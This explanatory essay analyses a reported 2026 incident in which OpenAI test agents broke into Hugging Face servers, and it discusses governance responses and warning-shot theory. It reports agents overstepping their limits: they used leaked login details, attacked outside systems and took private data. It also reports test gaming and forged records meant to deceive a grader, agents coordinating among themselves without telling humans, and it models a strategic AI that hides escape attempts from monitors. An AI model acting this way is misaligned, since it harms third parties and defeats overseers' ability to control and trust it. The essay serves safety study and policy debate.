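On 8 July an AI agent that had been stuck for hours posted a request for ideas in a part of OpenAI's systems that other agents could reach. Within hours more than 50 agents were posting there. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.

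The agents soon found a way to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read a published paper about the test and concluded that an automated grader would check their records and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. They set out to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so any of the agents could have passed by submitting a calculated flag, without the attack.

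The agents sought clues about the grader in private files at Hugging Face. On 10 July one agent found working login details that someone had left exposed on the internet, and by the next afternoon agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak. The model classified 97 as seeking the grader's code or information about it, and 21 as intending to help other agents, though the investigators had no time to check the labels closely. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the others.

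Many agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking an outside company was out of scope, then carried on, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". A few refused to join, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it thought the email would be manipulative. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none did. About 7% of the records they examined contained forged entries. The forgeries they found were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the grader, not people.

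Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on the 13th and announced the intrusion on the 16th. Meanwhile, other agents had attacked OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. An alarm on 19 July led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests, and a day later it realised that its agents had also attacked Hugging Face, where they had run code on dozens of servers and taken some private data. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

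### A small accident

The break-in was a small accident rather than a near miss. It did real but limited harm, of the kind people fear from loss of control. The agents pursued a goal their developers had not intended, and nobody stopped them for eleven days. Nothing suggests that the break-in came close to a catastrophe. The agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI could shut them down once it understood what they were doing.

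SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the lasting lessons are old ones about isolating risky code and guarding passwords, and that only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new. That is good advice for people who run servers. But the autonomy matters most as a warning about AI, because no person ordered the attack.

The closest precedent is the set of American laboratory lapses in 2014, when CDC staff sent out live anthrax they believed was dead. In both cases, an organisation was handling something dangerous partly to learn how to make it safer, and took fewer precautions because it wrongly thought the danger was contained. Both organisations also published their mistakes.

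OpenAI's safeguards failed at the same time, as Fouchier's critics said a laboratory's could. These tests ran without the protections around its public products and without the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software surrounding ChatGPT could make a model over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. It also found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

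There had been earlier signs. An agent left a note for other agents on 12 May, during training, and in late May, six weeks before the incident, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July the agents caused an outage, but the managers who dealt with it did not know how much this mattered. They had the affected system rebuilt, which happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed. The agents had a new message board within about a day.

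### What people said and what became binding

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It voluntarily paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. The company can reverse these decisions.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Garton Ash describes the letter as a call for a deliberate slowdown, which goes a step further than what they requested.

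According to *AIpocalypse Now* (Ferguson, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He wanted outside evaluators working inside the companies, common safety standards among democracies and, where possible, coordination with authoritarian governments. *The Perfect Apocalypse* (Bryant, 2026) reports that he also warned that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Amodei still opposed a general pause, but in November he outlined a law that would let the government block risky training and make companies wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

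Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was shaping the rules to suit itself. Ferguson, a historian, thought it was a bad sign that nearly everyone had agreed with Amodei so quickly. Krasodomski (2026) argued in *Is AI really getting out of control?* that people should heed Anthropic's warning, but not let it become "cover for entrenching US labs" or for more rivalry with China.

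The suspicion about Amodei's motives is reasonable, since a rich company can afford inspections that would bankrupt a newcomer. But a rule that profits the company proposing it can still be necessary. His motives also don't affect whether agents can escape, and the best evidence on that comes from a competitor's records.

Governments had mostly made proposals by early December:

- California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. A court has yet to decide whether that is true.
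- Members of Congress put forward three major proposals, each of which would create a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December, according to Transformer.
- The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on 23 November for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, Al Jazeera reported. His call binds nobody.
- The European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed. The Commission can fine companies and restrict their models' access to the market, though some lawyers argue that the law exempts research of this kind.

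The European step comes closest to having legal force, and it relies on a law that the EU passed in 2024. California is asking a court to act on a past event and is not writing a new rule either. Almost five months after the break-in, none of these responses had put a new legal limit on AI development. In 2014 the American government took about four months to pause funding for risky pathogen research, but it controlled that funding.

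### Whether only a crisis will bring agreement

In March 2026, before the break-in, Krasodomski and three colleagues at Chatham House, a London think tank, had argued that this kind of deadlock was to be expected. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to a clash of interests that better summits can't remove. The United States has the leading companies and little reason to let a treaty restrain them. China can't accept inspectors who would see the inner workings of its models. Most other countries care more about getting access to AI than about restricting it. The paper concludes that rapid progress "may only become possible" when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. The researchers do not want a crisis, but they want governments to have draft treaties and emergency powers ready for one.

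They support this with three case studies.

Wilkinson and colleagues' main example of a successful response to a crisis is the financial crisis of 2007–08, which wiped out more than $2 trillion in asset values and hit all the major economies at once. Governments created the Financial Stability Board to watch for dangers across the world's financial system and agreed on stricter rules for how much capital banks must hold, though poorer countries had little say in those rules. Wilkinson and colleagues think this worked because the harm was shared, experts understood the cause, and central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act.

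In May 2017, WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's health service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but very little changed internationally because no institution had the authority to act.

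COVID-19 was far deadlier than the other two, but it was the one that failed to produce a joint response. Countries argued over its origin and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization could not make them cooperate.

Only one of the three crises produced strong international rules. This is decent evidence that preparation matters once a crisis comes, but it can't show that a crisis is necessary, because the paper examines no case in which governments agreed without one. It mentions a possible example in passing. American officials had drafted an amendment to phase down certain refrigerant gases years before countries adopted it in 2016, and the paper names no disaster that led them to adopt it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty may be another example of agreement without a crisis.

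Wilkinson and colleagues expect a crisis to lead to lasting rules when its cause is undeniable, it harms all the major powers equally, it falls in a field with trusted experts, and that field already has institutions. The Hugging Face break-in fits the first and third conditions well but falls far short of the second, since one company's agents attacked another company and no government suffered much. The paper's criteria therefore gave no reason to expect a treaty.

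### Garton Ash's doubt

Garton Ash finds even the Chatham House view too optimistic. He is more than 90% sure that AI will cause some sort of disaster, but fears that even an "AI Hiroshima" would not bring humanity together. He expects companies to keep competing for profit, and the United States and China to keep competing for power, after a disaster.

The aftermath of the bombing of Hiroshima supports Garton Ash's pessimism, since the Baruch Plan failed even though both sides knew what the bomb had done to a city. But Hiroshima also showed that the bomb did what its owners wanted, which gave other governments a reason to build one. If an AI system killed many people after its developers lost control of it, rivals would learn that such a system is dangerous for its owner too. If a state or terrorist group used AI to kill people on purpose, the disaster would show how powerful the technology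 is, much as Hiroshima did. Garton Ash's pessimism is therefore more convincing about misuse than about loss of control.

Smaller events could make people less careful. One commenter on the LessWrong page *AI Hiroshima* expects developers to treat mishaps as encouragement, because "any non-catastrophic disaster is evidence that disasters are recoverable". The Hugging Face case could be read that way, since the agents got out, people shut them down, and OpenAI improved its defences.

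### A danger that can choose its moment

Small laboratory accidents are useful warnings partly because a virus can't choose when to escape. It leaks when somebody makes a mistake, whether or not it will spread far. Most leaks don't spread far, so people usually see many small accidents before a large one.

An AI system with goals of its own might hold back whenever it expected people to catch it. Suppose such a system gets 1,000 chances to escape. In 990 of them people would catch it and repair the damage, and in the other ten it would get away permanently. The chances come in random order, and the system tries whenever it judges that it would succeed. The table compares it with a virus that leaks at 1% of its chances, regardless of whether people could contain the leak.

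| What might escape | Escapes people would catch | Permanent escapes | Chance that the first is caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| A virus | 9.9 | 0.1 | 99% |
| An AI system that judges correctly 90% of the time | 99 | 9 | 92% |
| An AI system that judges correctly 99% of the time | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |
| An AI system that judges correctly 99.9% of the time | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| An AI system that always judges correctly | 0 | 10 | 0% |

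A system with fairly good judgment gives more warnings than the virus does, because it tries more often and still makes mistakes. The warnings disappear only when its judgment is nearly perfect. Judgment improves as models do, so a period with many small accidents could be followed by one with none, and people might mistake the lack of accidents for safety.

Some evidence suggests that models already adjust their behaviour when they think they are being tested. In September 2025 researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that they had trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly. Its rate of covert rule-breaking in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But models in the study often reasoned that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made them behave better. Part of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary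 use.

The agents in the Hugging Face case also knew they were in a test, but they still broke rules where they thought the grader could not see. They also tried to look honest in the records they imagined it was reading. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

### The case for early and visible failures

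The opposing view is that AI systems will fail early, often and visibly. Early models will be weaker than later ones, so most of their attempts at anything ambitious will go wrong. Developers run thousands of copies at once, and a mistake by one copy can expose the rest. Current models also write out much of their reasoning in words that people can read.

Most of what happened in July 2026 fits this view. The agents' early activity was so heavy that it crashed one of OpenAI's systems. They misjudged the grader completely, and they described their plans in their written reasoning. They often worked around automated security checks, but Wijk and colleagues found little sign that they were trying to hide from people. OpenAI later found that cheating and forbidden messages had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, a trend it could have seen before the attack.

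But nobody was looking when the first note between agents appeared, 68 days before the alarm that led OpenAI to stop the tests. Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Visible failures are warnings only if someone is watching and has the authority to act. OpenAI has since required monitors on all its more capable models when they use software tools in training or testing. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

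The known incidents are also a biased sample, because an agent that hid its actions well would not be among them. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that they had missed subtler forgeries. They had about 1,300 records, many far too long for a person to read, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

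OpenAI set the limits of the six-day inquiry and could remove confidential material from the report. One reader on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected to those terms and wanted the law to require something closer to an American air-crash investigation, in which a neutral body has full access and decides what to publish. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has called for independent investigators to trace such behaviour to the training that produced it, check whether a developer's remedies would work, and ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The inquiry did not cover that last question.
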